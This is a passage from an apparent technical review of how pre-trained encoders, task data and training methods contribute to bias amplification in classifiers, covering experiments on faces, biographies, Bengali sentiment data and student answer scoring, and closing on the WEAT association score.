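
For 7 of the 11 attributes, the gender-trained encoder produced no larger a difference than the worst control. It produced a larger one for the other 4 (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). This count is weak evidence by itself, because if all four encoders were equivalent, each would produce the largest difference for about a quarter of the attributes, or roughly 3 of the 11.

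Two factors distinguished the affected attributes. One was the correlation between the attribute and gender in the task data, which Wang and Russakovsky express as women's share of the people who have the attribute. The other was salience, or how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender. To measure salience, they trained a network on images in which the attribute and gender always coincided, then tested which of the two it had learned. They included each attribute at its natural correlation and again with the correlation set to 80%, which gave 22 observations. The encoder's bias had more influence when the correlation was stronger (a coefficient of 2.19, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute (1.30, from 0.27 to 2.34).

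The intervals are wide, but the result fits the argument from Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning retains an encoder's sensitivity to gender when gender helps with the task, especially when the attribute is hard to see. The encoder and the task data interact here, so neither alone determines the bias.

The encoder's effect on bias also depended on the number of task examples. For earrings, the gender-trained and control encoders gave equally biased classifiers from about 512 images onwards. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely tied to gender, this took about 4,096 images. A network trained from scratch was fairer than either at small sample sizes but much less accurate, and it matched their accuracy only when trained on the full set of 130,000 images. If text behaves similarly, the set of biographies is far larger than the size at which the choice of encoder stops affecting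 bias, which would explain why altering RoBERTa had so little effect.

More data does not always help, however. Wang and Russakovsky divided COCO's photographs of everyday scenes into a half in which the objects strongly predict a person's gender and a half in which they predict it weakly. They compared an encoder trained on gender with one trained to recognise outdoor parks, and measured directional bias amplification. The choice of encoder affected amplification only in the first half, where the difference between the encoders grew when the task data increased from 1,000 images to 10,000. The researchers suggest that these data were so skewed that relying on gender still helped the classifier make correct predictions. Large datasets may override an encoder's bias only if that bias does not improve predictions on the task.

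### Correcting the bias through the task data

Wang and Russakovsky next asked whether a developer could keep a biased encoder and change the task data instead. They set the proportion of women among people with an attribute to 20% or 80% in the test data and varied it from 0% to 100% in the training data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

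The clearest case used MoCo, an encoder pre-trained on unlabeled images, to detect bags under the eyes. Women were 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the test data.

| Women's share in training data | New images: AUC | New images: FPR difference | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
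| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

With training data that matched the test data, the classifier wrongly detected bags under men's eyes 46 percentage points more often than under women's. Changing the share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points without lowering the AUC. This required collecting new images, although the total stayed at 1,024. Giving more weight to the existing images of women with the attribute had a smaller effect but required no new ones. With only 128 images, the mix had to change more for a similar reduction.

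On COCO the effect of each step was less regular. An encoder pre-trained on photographs of places detected chairs with an AUC of 0.84 and an FPR difference of −0.024, while MoCo was less accurate but also less biased, at 0.81 and −0.015. Raising women's share of the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% shrank the first encoder's difference to −0.002 at the same AUC. For every encoder and attribute they examined in detail, the researchers found a mix that reduced bias with little loss of accuracy. They found these mixes by looking at the test results, which is easier than choosing one in advance. A developer would need a separate validation set and might do slightly worse.

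They found similar results when the encoder lacked exposure to one kind of example. They built a category such as "light hair" from two subcategories, blond and brown, and pre-trained one encoder on each. Across 12 such pairs, classifiers recognised a subcategory less well if their encoder had not learned it in pre-training. The loss in AUC averaged 0.124 with 128 task images and 0.036 with 1,024, even though the two subcategories were equally common in the task data.

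Balanced task data thus did not remove the encoder's effect, but extra examples of the neglected subcategory could offset it. Raising that subcategory from 10% to 30% of the positive examples brought the less suitable encoder level with the better one in 6 of the 12 pairs when there were 128 images, and in 8 when there were 1,024.

A more realistic test used 15 household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world at different income levels. The researchers fine-tuned on 128 images, 90% from COCO, whose photographs come mostly from richer regions, and the rest from Dollar Street. An encoder pre-trained on GeoDE, a geographically diverse dataset, placed the right object among its top five guesses 13.1% of the time, against 8.4% for an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. Doubling the Dollar Street share of the task data to 20%, or about 13 more photographs,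 raised the ImageNet encoder's accuracy to 21.7%. A small amount of task data can therefore compensate for a weaker encoder, but the choice of encoder may still matter, because the GeoDE encoder would presumably have improved with those photographs too.

The same distinction between remedy and source applies to all these corrections. A developer can offset a bias with the right task data, but the bias may still have come from the encoder.

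### Why rebalancing failed on the biographies

Steed and colleagues also tried to correct the bias through the task data, which seemed to explain it. They made the most obvious change, discarding biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until the numbers were equal. The classifier's pattern of bias still correlated at 0.94 with the original, and the gaps for surgeons, nurses, models and DJs barely changed.

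A difference between text and images cannot be the reason. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) froze BERT and trained a small network on its vectors for the same biographies. Balancing men and women within each occupation reduced the typical TPR gap from 16.0 to 9.7 points, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), which covers online comments as well as faces, finds that balancing rivals far more elaborate methods. But in the leakage experiments of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, rebalancing barely reduced amplification on the image datasets COCO and imSitu.

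Freezing the encoder does not explain the difference either. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies, as Steed and colleagues had. Discarding examples to balance the genders in each occupation cut the correlation between the TPR gap and women's share from 0.76 to 0.32, averaged over ten runs. The total gap in false positive rates fell from 0.08 to 0.03.

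These results are hard to reconcile with Steed and colleagues'. If the original gaps correlate at 0.76 with women's share, and the gaps after rebalancing correlate at 0.94 with the original ones, then the new gaps must correlate with women's share at 0.49 or more, but Orgad and colleagues found 0.32. One team measured gaps as ratios and the other as differences, which may explain part of the disagreement.

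Dataset size is another possible explanation, because the face experiments used about a thousand images. But *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) describes a network fine-tuned on 162,770 CelebA images to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the dataset. Discarding images to balance the groups still improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. Han and colleagues also rebalanced a large dataset successfully, keeping 37,000 of 257,000 biographies.

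Small groups limit what balancing can achieve. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) notes that the biographies include fewer than 100 female DJs and fewer than 100 male paralegals. A balanced set would have fewer than 200 examples of each occupation. Such small numbers might explain why balancing would fail for DJs, but they are a less likely explanation for surgeons and nurses, who are far more numerous.

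The balancing method also matters. Orgad and colleagues found that repeating biographies of the scarcer gender barely helped, with a correlation of 0.73. When Han and colleagues gave those biographies more weight instead of discarding others, the gap fell only to 13.9 points and accuracy dropped to 75.7%. For images, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that balancing methods differ dramatically in accuracy for the worst-served group but almost not at all in average accuracy. A large network may memorise the few examples it sees repeatedly. Steed and colleagues, however, used the method that usually works best.

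### Proxy words

A more promising explanation is that the studies differed in whether the rebalanced biographies contained pronouns. Steed and colleagues deleted pronouns before rebalancing, while Orgad and colleagues treated deletion as a separate remedy and left them in. Without pronouns, a classifier can infer gender only from proxies such as "mother" or the name of a women's college, and balancing the numbers of men and women does not balance these proxies.

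Suppose half the nurses and half the surgeons in the task data are women. The word "mother" appears in 20% of the female nurses' biographies, 5% of the female surgeons' and none of the men's. Overall, it appears in 10% of the nurses' biographies and 2.5% of the surgeons', so it multiplies the odds of "nurse" by four. This hurts only female surgeons, even though the data are balanced by gender.

If the pronouns remain, a classifier can partly compensate. Among women, the absence of "mother" multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. When gender is hidden, the factor is only 0.975/0.90, or 1.08, because many of the biographies without the word belong to men. A classifier that uses the pronouns can therefore raise the odds more for female surgeons whose biographies omit the word.

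Another experiment by Han and colleagues is consistent with this account. They gave the classifier each person's group as an additional input. On tweets, where the task was to detect sentiment and the groups were defined by two varieties of American English, balancing alone reduced the TPR gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points, and adding the group reduced it further to 13.8. Without balancing, adding the group widened the gap to 65.2. On the biographies, adding gender after balancing changed the gap only from 9.7 to 9.2, which is within the variation between runs.

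The most direct evidence comes from *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), which repeated Steed and colleagues' main experiments with BERT. As before, altering the encoder had little effect on the classifier, and rebalancing the biographies left its bias almost unchanged. Baksi and colleagues then searched BERT's vocabulary for common words whose vectors lay close to those of "he" and "she", checked the list by hand, and deleted the top 75 words from the biographies.

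After the deletion, the bias of the pre-trained classifier shrank for every occupation. Deleting the words on a second list, built from an older set of word vectors, had much the same effect. Baksi and colleagues plot the reductions but give no average, and they do not discuss how much useful information was lost with the deleted words. They write in their abstract that even slight changes to co-occurrence rates in the task data significantly affect bias. This claim fits the results of deleting proxies but not those of their rebalancing experiment.

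Their results suggest that the encoder also contributes to the bias. Without pre-training, deleting the proxies brought the bias close to zero in every occupation, but with pre-training some remained. The pre-trained model may have detected subtler signs of gender in the remaining text, or carried over associations from pre-training. Either way, pre-training made the bias harder to remove, as it did with toxic comments.

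The kind of bias probably matters too. For the face experiments, Wang and Russakovsky created most of the imbalance by selecting images, so selecting different images could undo it. CelebA's photographs are also closely framed and contain few objects that could stand in for gender. In the biographies, men and women may differ in writing style and specialty, and changing the number of each does not remove those differences. COCO and imSitu, with their varied scenes, resemble the biographies in this respect. A direct test would rebalance the same biographies with and without pronouns, using the same encoder and measure of bias.

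Even where rebalancing works, the improvement may not last. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on balanced data, then trained a new classification layer on top of it. The correlation between the TPR gap and women's share rose from 0.32 back to 0.70, so most of the correction had apparently been in the original classification layer.

### Crossing encoders with many datasets

Most of these studies vary either the encoder or the task data and hold the other fixed. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), Das, Guha and Semaan varied both. They used two encoders, mBERT, which was pre-trained on 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which was pre-trained specifically on Bengali. They fine-tuned each encoder separately on all 19 Bengali datasets they could find for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative.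 They then compared the 38 classifiers' predictions for sentences that differed only in the gender, religion or nationality they suggested.

Some differences were extreme. Bengali has two common words for water, one typical of Bangladesh and the other of India. One classifier gave the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" a positive score of 0.98 with the Bangladeshi word and 0.11 with the Indian one. Overall, 61% of the classifiers scored sentences about men more positively, while 24% gave higher scores to sentences about women.

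If the task data decided the direction of the bias, classifiers trained on the same dataset should favour the same group, whichever of the two encoders they use. The table shows the number of datasets for which both classifiers more often favoured the same group, based on the published results for each combination of encoder and dataset. The last column gives the number of datasets expected if the two directions were unrelated, given how often each encoder favoured each group.

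| Identity | Same direction | Opposite directions | Same direction expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10 | 9 | 10.9 |
| Religion (one tie left out) | 10 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Nationality | 9 | 10 | 9.3 |

The direction of bias with one encoder did not predict its direction with the other. For instance, two datasets consistently led mBERT to favour women and BanglaBERT to favour men. Each encoder also favoured different groups after training on different datasets, so the encoder alone did not determine the direction. The encoder did affect how consistent the bias was. Of the 19 mBERT classifiers, 17 favoured the same gender in all ten samples of test sentences, compared with 13 of the BanglaBERT classifiers.

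This looks like a strong interaction between encoder and data, but it could be chance. Das and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their ten samples vary the test sentences, not the training run. The task may also make scattered results more likely. Whether a product review is positive rarely depends on the gender or nationality of anyone in it, so the labels do little to push the bias in one direction. In the biographies, by contrast, gender and occupation are closely linked, and classifiers with very different encoders developed the same bias.

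Itzhak and colleagues trained two pre-trained language models on each of two sets of instruction data. They described each model by its scores for 32 cognitive biases, and in more detail by 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. The models clustered more closely by pre-trained model than by instruction data, and the team concludes that instruction training makes only minor adjustments. However, these models generate text and have no task labels of the kind a classifier learns from. General instructions probably also include few examples that would reward or penalise a preference for "90% survival" over "10% mortality", so training on them had little chance to replace what the models had already learned.

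## The view that amplification comes from how the classifier learns

A third view is that amplification comes from how the classifier is trained. The classifier in *Bias in Bios* recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, and the scarcity of female surgeons in the data does not by itself explain why. Many different sets of weights would fit the same training set about equally well, and the training algorithm, the size of the model and the number of examples determine which set the classifier ends up with. If training tends to favour certain features or certain groups' examples, the classifier's disparity can exceed any in the encoder or the labels. If this view is right, amplification should change when a developer changes the training method but keeps the encoder and the task data fixed.

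Much of the evidence comes from models trained from random weights, so we can only infer that it applies to classifiers built on pre-trained encoders.

### Overprediction that better training cannot remove

Some bias amplification occurs because it makes a classifier more accurate. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures it as the share of inputs that a classifier puts in a class minus the true share. When an input is unclear, the most accurate guess is the more common class. Suppose 75% of inputs belong to one class, and the features separate the two classes poorly, with averages half a standard deviation apart. By the paper's formula, the most accurate possible classifier puts about 99% of inputs in the common class, 24 points too many. Correcting this excess would make the classifier less accurate. If the classes are equally common, the formula gives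 zero amplification however poor the features are. The formula assumes that the features are normally distributed and independent within each class.

The formula doesn't include groups, but it suggests one way a weak encoder could harm a group. If the encoder separates the classes less clearly for women than for men, a head will tend to predict the common class more often for women.

### Many weak features that point the same way

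To isolate the effect of training, Leino and colleagues simulated data with two equally common classes, for which the best classifier overpredicts neither. Each class had one strong feature, and many additional weak features all pointed to the same class. They then trained a logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch.

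With 100 to 1,000 examples, training gave the weak features too much weight. Each error alone would have little effect, but they all pushed predictions towards the same class. The overprediction grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew. The evidence for this part of the account comes from simulation, whereas the team proved the formula for unavoidable bias.

In an invented example, a head has to tell nurses from surgeons, and there are as many nurses as surgeons. One number in each vector, the nursing number, averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. Another, the surgical number, averages 0 for nurses and 1 for surgeons. Both have a standard deviation of 1. A further 100 numbers average 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, but their standard deviation is 10, so each is nearly useless alone. Within each occupation, all the numbers are independent and follow bell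 curves. The head adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and predicts "nurse" if the total is above zero. The most accurate weights are 1 for the nursing number, −1 for the surgical number and 0.01 for each weak number, with a constant of −0.5.

| | Best weights | Weak weights tripled | Weak weights tripled, constant refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each weak number | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
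| Constant | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Nurses labelled "nurse" | 80.7% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Surgeons labelled "nurse" | 19.3% | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| Everyone labelled "nurse" | 50.0% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 76.4% | 77.5% |

Tripling the weak weights leaves the surgeons' average total at −1.5 but nearly doubles the spread of their totals, so more surgeons have totals above zero by chance. The nurses' average rises from 1.5 to 3.5, which more than offsets the wider spread. The head therefore makes more mistakes about surgeons and fewer about nurses. Refitting the constant removes the overprediction but recovers only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky's threshold adjustment on COCO was the same kind of repair.

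Suppose the weak numbers also differ by gender, with each averaging 0.5 higher for female surgeons than for male ones, perhaps because it partly reflects feminine wording. The gap between the two groups' mean totals is then 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 with the best weights and 1.5 with the tripled ones. Refitting the constant does not change this gap, since it moves everyone's total by the same amount. Feature-wise amplification could therefore turn a small difference in an encoder's vectors into a sizeable difference between groups, although Leino and colleagues did not test for that.

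Their comparison of training algorithms is the most direct evidence for the third view. A support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, showed the same bias as logistic regression when both were trained with SGD. When trained with a different algorithm on the same data, the support vector machine showed little bias. Logistic regression also showed a weaker bias, and in fewer cases, when trained with L-BFGS.

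Results on real data fit this account less well. Leino and colleagues trained a VGG16 image network to predict which CelebA faces are labelled "attractive", and it overpredicted the label by 7.7 points. Removing the weakest features from its last layer cut this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. But only 50.2% of the features pointed towards the overpredicted class, and balancing the number of features pointing towards each class changed nothing. On a set of prostate data, a logistic regression put almost everyone in one class, although only 44.4% of the features pointed towards that class. Removing weak features raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%. Weak features evidently did harm in both cases, but the harm could not have been predicted from how many features pointed towards each class.

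A linear head on a frozen encoder fits this account because it has hundreds or thousands of inputs and often few training examples. Leino and colleagues treat the last layer of their image networks as this kind of model. However, they do not compare pre-trained encoders, so how much amplification arises this way in such heads can still only be inferred.

### Setting the bias by hand

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built image datasets with exactly controlled bias from Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. For each experiment, they randomly labelled half of the classes positive and the other half negative. They then created two groups, inverted and unaltered images, by inverting the pixel values of positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and of negative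 images with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to the label, and at ε = 1/2 it determines the label.

The team trained ResNets on these tasks without a pre-trained encoder and measured bias amplification with the attribute-to-task score from *Directional Bias Amplification*. Inversion is very easy to see, and a network trained to detect it was right for 100% of Fashion MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-100 images.

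At ε = 0.3, about 80% of inverted images are negative. A classifier that used only inversion would call all of them negative and be right about 80% of the time. It would predict negative for 100% of inverted images when about 80% are negative, which gives an amplification score of about 0.20. To be right more often, the classifier has to recognise what is in the picture.

| What the team varied or measured | What happened to amplification |
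|---|---|
| Bias in the labels | Zero at ε = 0, then rising until the bias was close to its maximum |
| Size of the network, or the penalty on its weights | Lowest at a middling capacity, higher on both sides |
| Number of training examples | Lower for very small and very large training sets |
| Overconfidence | Fell and then rose as larger networks became more overconfident |
| Training time | Highest early on, then falling, with a slight rise near the end |

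A classifier is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. Hall and colleagues describe the relation between overconfidence and amplification as weak.

Accuracy rose steadily as the networks became deeper or wider, while amplification fell and then rose. Accuracy was highest with a weight penalty of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest with a penalty of 0.00052. A developer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore choose a model that amplifies bias more than necessary.

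Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because they can extract only easy features. Large networks can extract both easy and hard features, and may use inversion to become more confident. A network trained on very few examples may overfit and never learn the link between group and label, which it would need to learn before it could exaggerate it. These explanations are conjectures, but the team tested the idea behind the first one.

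At ε = 0.3, the networks quickly became accurate on images that had the usual label for their group. Accuracy on the other images started very low and climbed slowly, as would be expected if the networks learned inversion first. The team swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the object defined the group, and the networks then reduced the bias early in training. In another test, the team blended two photographs, one showing the class and one showing the group, and varied which was more visible. Amplification was negative when the group was hard to see. It began to climb once the group image was more visible than the class image, and became positive as the group image became even more visible.

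Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this early stage in a simplified network. Let α be the share of training examples whose group matches its usual label, *g* the strength of the group feature and *c* the strength of the feature that really defines the class. The group feature dominates early learning if

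*g* × (2α − 1) > *c*.

At ε = 0.3, α is 0.8, so the group feature must be more than 1.67 times as strong as the true one. At α = 0.95, it only needs to be more than 1.11 times as strong. At α = 0.5, the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold, which is consistent with there being no amplification at ε = 0. While the group feature dominates, the classifier is on average wrong about everyone whose group does not match the label.

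A feature that the classifier learns early can keep its influence as training continues. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easy misleading feature slows the learning of the true one, and that the misleading feature's weights in the last layer stay stable, especially when that feature is strongly correlated with the label.

Inverted images are a crude stand-in for gender or ethnicity, which show up in many features, but the result agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's finding on pre-trained face encoders that the encoder's bias mattered more if gender was easier to learn than the attribute. For a head on a frozen encoder, how easy each feature is to learn depends largely on how the encoder represents it. The same head and task data might therefore amplify bias with one encoder and reduce it with another. Checking this in advance would mean training a model to recognise people's group,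 which many developers would rather avoid.

### One joint model or a separate model for each group

A classifier can also widen the accuracy gap between groups when group and label are unrelated and the groups are equal in size. The baseline here is a pair of models, each trained on one group. Suppose these models reach 90% accuracy for one group and 86% for the other, while a single model trained on both groups reaches 91% and 83%. The gap grows from 4 points to 8, an amplification factor of 2.

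Bell and Sagun introduced this comparison in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022). They combined an easy task, such as telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, such as telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, and treated the two as groups of equal size. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights amplified the accuracy gap by a factor of 1.19. LeNet, a much simpler network, had a factor of 0.84, possibly because it was too weak to do well on either group.

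In one experiment, Bell and Sagun trained heads on features from a frozen encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The heads learned to recognise 138 kinds of object in the Dollar Street photographs, with equal numbers of images from each quarter of the income range. The gaps between the poorest households and the others were wider with a joint head than with separate heads. ImageNet contains few pictures from poor regions, which may be why objects in the poorest homes were harder to recognise to begin with, but they point out that this cannot explain the widening, because the joint and separate heads used the same encoder. The mix of objects differed between income groups, so the joint head may have learned to favour objects common in richer homes.

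Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out the mathematics of this comparison for ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a number and penalises large weights. In their setting, an example *x* from group *s* has the label

*y* = *x* · *w*ₛ + noise.

The groups may differ in how their features vary, in the true weights *w*ₛ and in the amount of noise. The team represents model size by passing the *d* original features through *m* random combinations before fitting, which imitates a very simple neural network with *m* parameters. They let *d*, *m* and the number of examples *n* grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. In that limit, chance variation averages out and each group's expected error can be calculated from a set of equations.

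Write *R*ₛ(*f*) for the error of a model *f* on group *s*. If *f* is the joint model and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the separate ones, the amplification factor is

|*R*₂(*f*) − *R*₁(*f*)| / |*R*₂(*f*₂) − *R*₁(*f*₁)|.

The main prediction is that this factor can exceed 1 even when the groups are equal in size and there is no misleading correlation. When features outnumber examples, amplification peaks where the joint model has about as many parameters as examples. A model of that size can just barely fit every label, including the noise, and its errors on new data rise sharply. With 10,000 examples in two equal groups, this happens at about 10,000 parameters for the joint model but at about 5,000 for each separate model, which has half the data. Near 5,000 parameters, the theory predicts a factor below 1. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the amount of data each model is trained on and not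 from mixing the groups, although Subramonian and colleagues show that this does not account for the whole pattern.

A strong penalty on the weights brings the factor close to 1. Weakening the penalty generally raises the factor when parameters outnumber examples and lowers it when there are fewer parameters than examples. Since a weaker penalty has roughly the same effect as longer training, large models should amplify more as training goes on. Hall and colleagues observed the opposite for most of training, but they measured a different kind of amplification, comparing predictions with labels in a setting where the groups helped to predict the class.

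Simulated data matched the theory closely. The team also trained a convolutional network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in handwritten images, which they coloured red or green at random. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. As the theory predicted, joint training shrank the gap in performance between the colours. When each colour had its own network, performance differed considerably, while the joint network did about equally well on both because it had learned from the cleaner red examples. This result supports the theory, but in a case where joint training reduces bias. The evidence that balanced groups can suffer amplification comes from the simulations and from Bell and Sagun's experiments.

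Applying the theory to pre-trained encoders is an extrapolation. A linear head on RoBERTa-large has 1,024 features, so the theory would predict strong amplification when the head is trained on roughly a thousand labelled examples. But the theory assumes that vectors are normally distributed, and real ones are not. A head also usually predicts a category rather than a number. Subramonian and colleagues caution that nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways.

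### Easy features take up more of the representation

An encoder may represent both the right feature and a misleading one, but unequally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

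The easy fact nevertheless accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When the team kept only the two directions along which the vectors varied most, they could still read the easy fact perfectly but could do no better than guess the hard one. Recovering the hard fact took at least four directions. Training the networks on the hard fact first narrowed the gap without closing it, so the order of learning explains only part of the difference. A follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues' *Representation biases* (2025), suggests that another part comes from the different ways networks represent linear and nonlinear features.

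The team then built classifiers on top of these representations, a miniature version of the two-stage pipeline. The new label depended equally on the easy and hard facts, so an ideal classifier would have given them equal weight. The classifiers used both about equally when the facts were only loosely related to the label, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strongly related to it. In the strong case, the easy fact alone probably already predicts most of the labels, leaving few errors from which to learn the hard one.

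This fills a gap in Holstege and colleagues' account of linear heads, in which a penalty on large weights favours directions along which the vectors vary a lot. Pre-training may give easy features more of this variation. If gender is easier to infer from a biography than surgical expertise is, a head could lean on gender even though the encoder represents both accurately. Testing whether the encoder contains the right information would not reveal the problem.

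Artificial lists are very different from biographies, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, some image networks learn colour before shape but end up relying more on shape. However, the experiment uses a separate encoder and head, which most of the evidence for this view lacks.

### Scoring English learners' answers

*BRIDGE the Gap* measured amplification in a fully fine-tuned BERT that scored short science answers by eighth-grade students in California. Human raters had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The study used five questions with about 200,000 answers each, roughly 30,000 of them from students still learning English. To imitate a small dataset, the team trained on 1% of the training answers, or about 1,400 per question. By the published counts, each training set would have held only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners.

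The raters gave the top score less often to English learners than to other students, and BERT widened this gap on all five questions. The gap grew by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. The increase was statistically significant for every question over ten training runs.

The study breaks this increase down into errors. Let FP be the share of a group's answers that wrongly receive the top score, and FN the share that wrongly miss it. Amplification equals

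(FP for other students − FP for English learners) + (FN for English learners − FN for other students).

For example, if the model wrongly gives the top score to 3% of other students' answers and 1% of English learners', and wrongly withholds it from 2% in each group, amplification is 2 points. The study attributes the real increase to training that minimises the average error over all answers. Top-scoring English learners wrote fewer than 1% of the answers, so mistakes about these students hardly affect this average. BERT may then learn to treat the phrasing of fluent speakers as a sign of a good answer. Whether a student is an English learner can be predicted from BERT's vectors, even among answers with the same score, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83.

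If the rare answers' low weight in the average were the whole problem, repeating them should help. The team added 20 examples to each training set in several ways, and the averages over the five questions can be calculated from the published results.

| Added to the training data | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 |
| Copies of the rare answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of the rare answers | 1.31 |
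| 20 more real answers of the same kind | 0.90 |
| 20 synthetic answers | 0.67 |

A language model wrote the synthetic answers by rewriting other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners. Copies and paraphrases barely helped or made things worse, so the problem seems to be a lack of variety more than a lack of weight. Even real answers clearly improved results on only three of the five questions, with almost no improvement on the fourth and slightly worse results on the fifth. Many of these differences were about the same size as the variation between runs.

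These results come from a large pre-trained encoder, unlike most of the evidence for this view. But the study had no control encoder and no model trained from scratch, so it cannot show whether BERT's pre-training increased or reduced the amplification.

### A rival explanation, or an account of how encoder and task combine?

Learning is a separate cause of amplification only if changing the training alters the bias while the encoder and the task data stay the same. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) report such a case in *BiasFlow*. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and measured accuracy for the combination of hair colour and gender that each network classified least accurately. They trained one network with GroupDRO, which focuses on whichever group currently has the highest error, then froze its encoder and trained a new head on the same biased data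 in the ordinary way.

| Encoder | Head | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 40.0% |
| GroupDRO | Trained with the encoder by GroupDRO | 86.3% |
| GroupDRO | New head, ordinary training | 40.7% |
| GroupDRO, with a penalty for separating men from women | New head, ordinary training | 64.1% |

The second and third rows of the table have the same encoder, so the 45.6-point difference between them comes from how the head learned. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) also finds that GroupDRO's benefit comes largely from better last-layer weights rather than a better representation. The last two rows show that the encoder matters too. The penalty pulled the average vectors of men and women with the same hair colour closer together, and a head trained in the ordinary way on the same biased data then did 23.4 points better.

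The task data also matter. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) shows that retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset without the misleading correlation, can match much more complex methods. The encoder already contained the features needed for a less biased classifier, but ordinary training on biased data had given them too little weight.

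These results better support an account of how the encoder and task data combine than a rival to the other two views. The encoder affects how easily a head can use gender, the task data determine how much gender helps to predict the labels, and the training method affects how much the head relies on it. This process could make skewed task data do more harm with a biased encoder than with a control. Hall and colleagues' networks also had nothing to amplify when group and label were unrelated.

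Some of the evidence points to a separate contribution from learning. Leino and colleagues changed the bias by changing only the algorithm, and Bell and Sagun found wider gaps with balanced groups. But those effects required either lopsided weak features or one group that was harder than the other. With a pre-trained encoder, both conditions depend partly on the encoder. Deng and colleagues' encoders had already learned the same hair-colour task, so the size of their effects may not carry over to a general-purpose encoder and a new task.

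## Do bias scores of an encoder predict the bias of its classifiers?

If classifiers inherit bias from their encoders, an encoder with a high bias score should tend to produce classifiers with wide gaps between groups. If the task data or the learning process determines the bias instead, the encoder's score should predict little. A reliable score would also let developers reject an encoder before labelling any data. If a score fails to predict a classifier's bias, the encoder's bias may not reach the classifier, or the score may be a poor measure of the bias that does.

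### Association tests and probes

The most common score is the word embedding association test (WEAT). It compares two sets of target words, such as stereotypically male jobs (*T*₁) and stereotypically female jobs (*T*₂), with two sets of attribute words, such as "he" and "him" (*A*₁) and "she" and "her" (*A*₂). Each target word *t* has an association

*s*(*t*) = mean of cos(*t*, *a*) over *A*₁ − mean of cos(*t*, *a*) over *A*₂,

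where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is an effect size:

(mean of *s* over *T*₁ − mean of *s* over *T*₂) / (standard deviation of *s* over all target words).

Suppose *s* is 0.10 for "surgeon", 0.06 for "engineer", −0.04 for "librarian" and −0.12 for "nurse". The two means are 0.08 and −0.08, the standard deviation is 0.086, and the effect size is 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. If every association were ten times weaker, the effect size would still be 1.86, because the difference between the means and the standard deviation would both shrink by the same factor. WEAT therefore measures how cleanly the two sets of jobs separate by gender, and is a poor guide to how strong the associations are.

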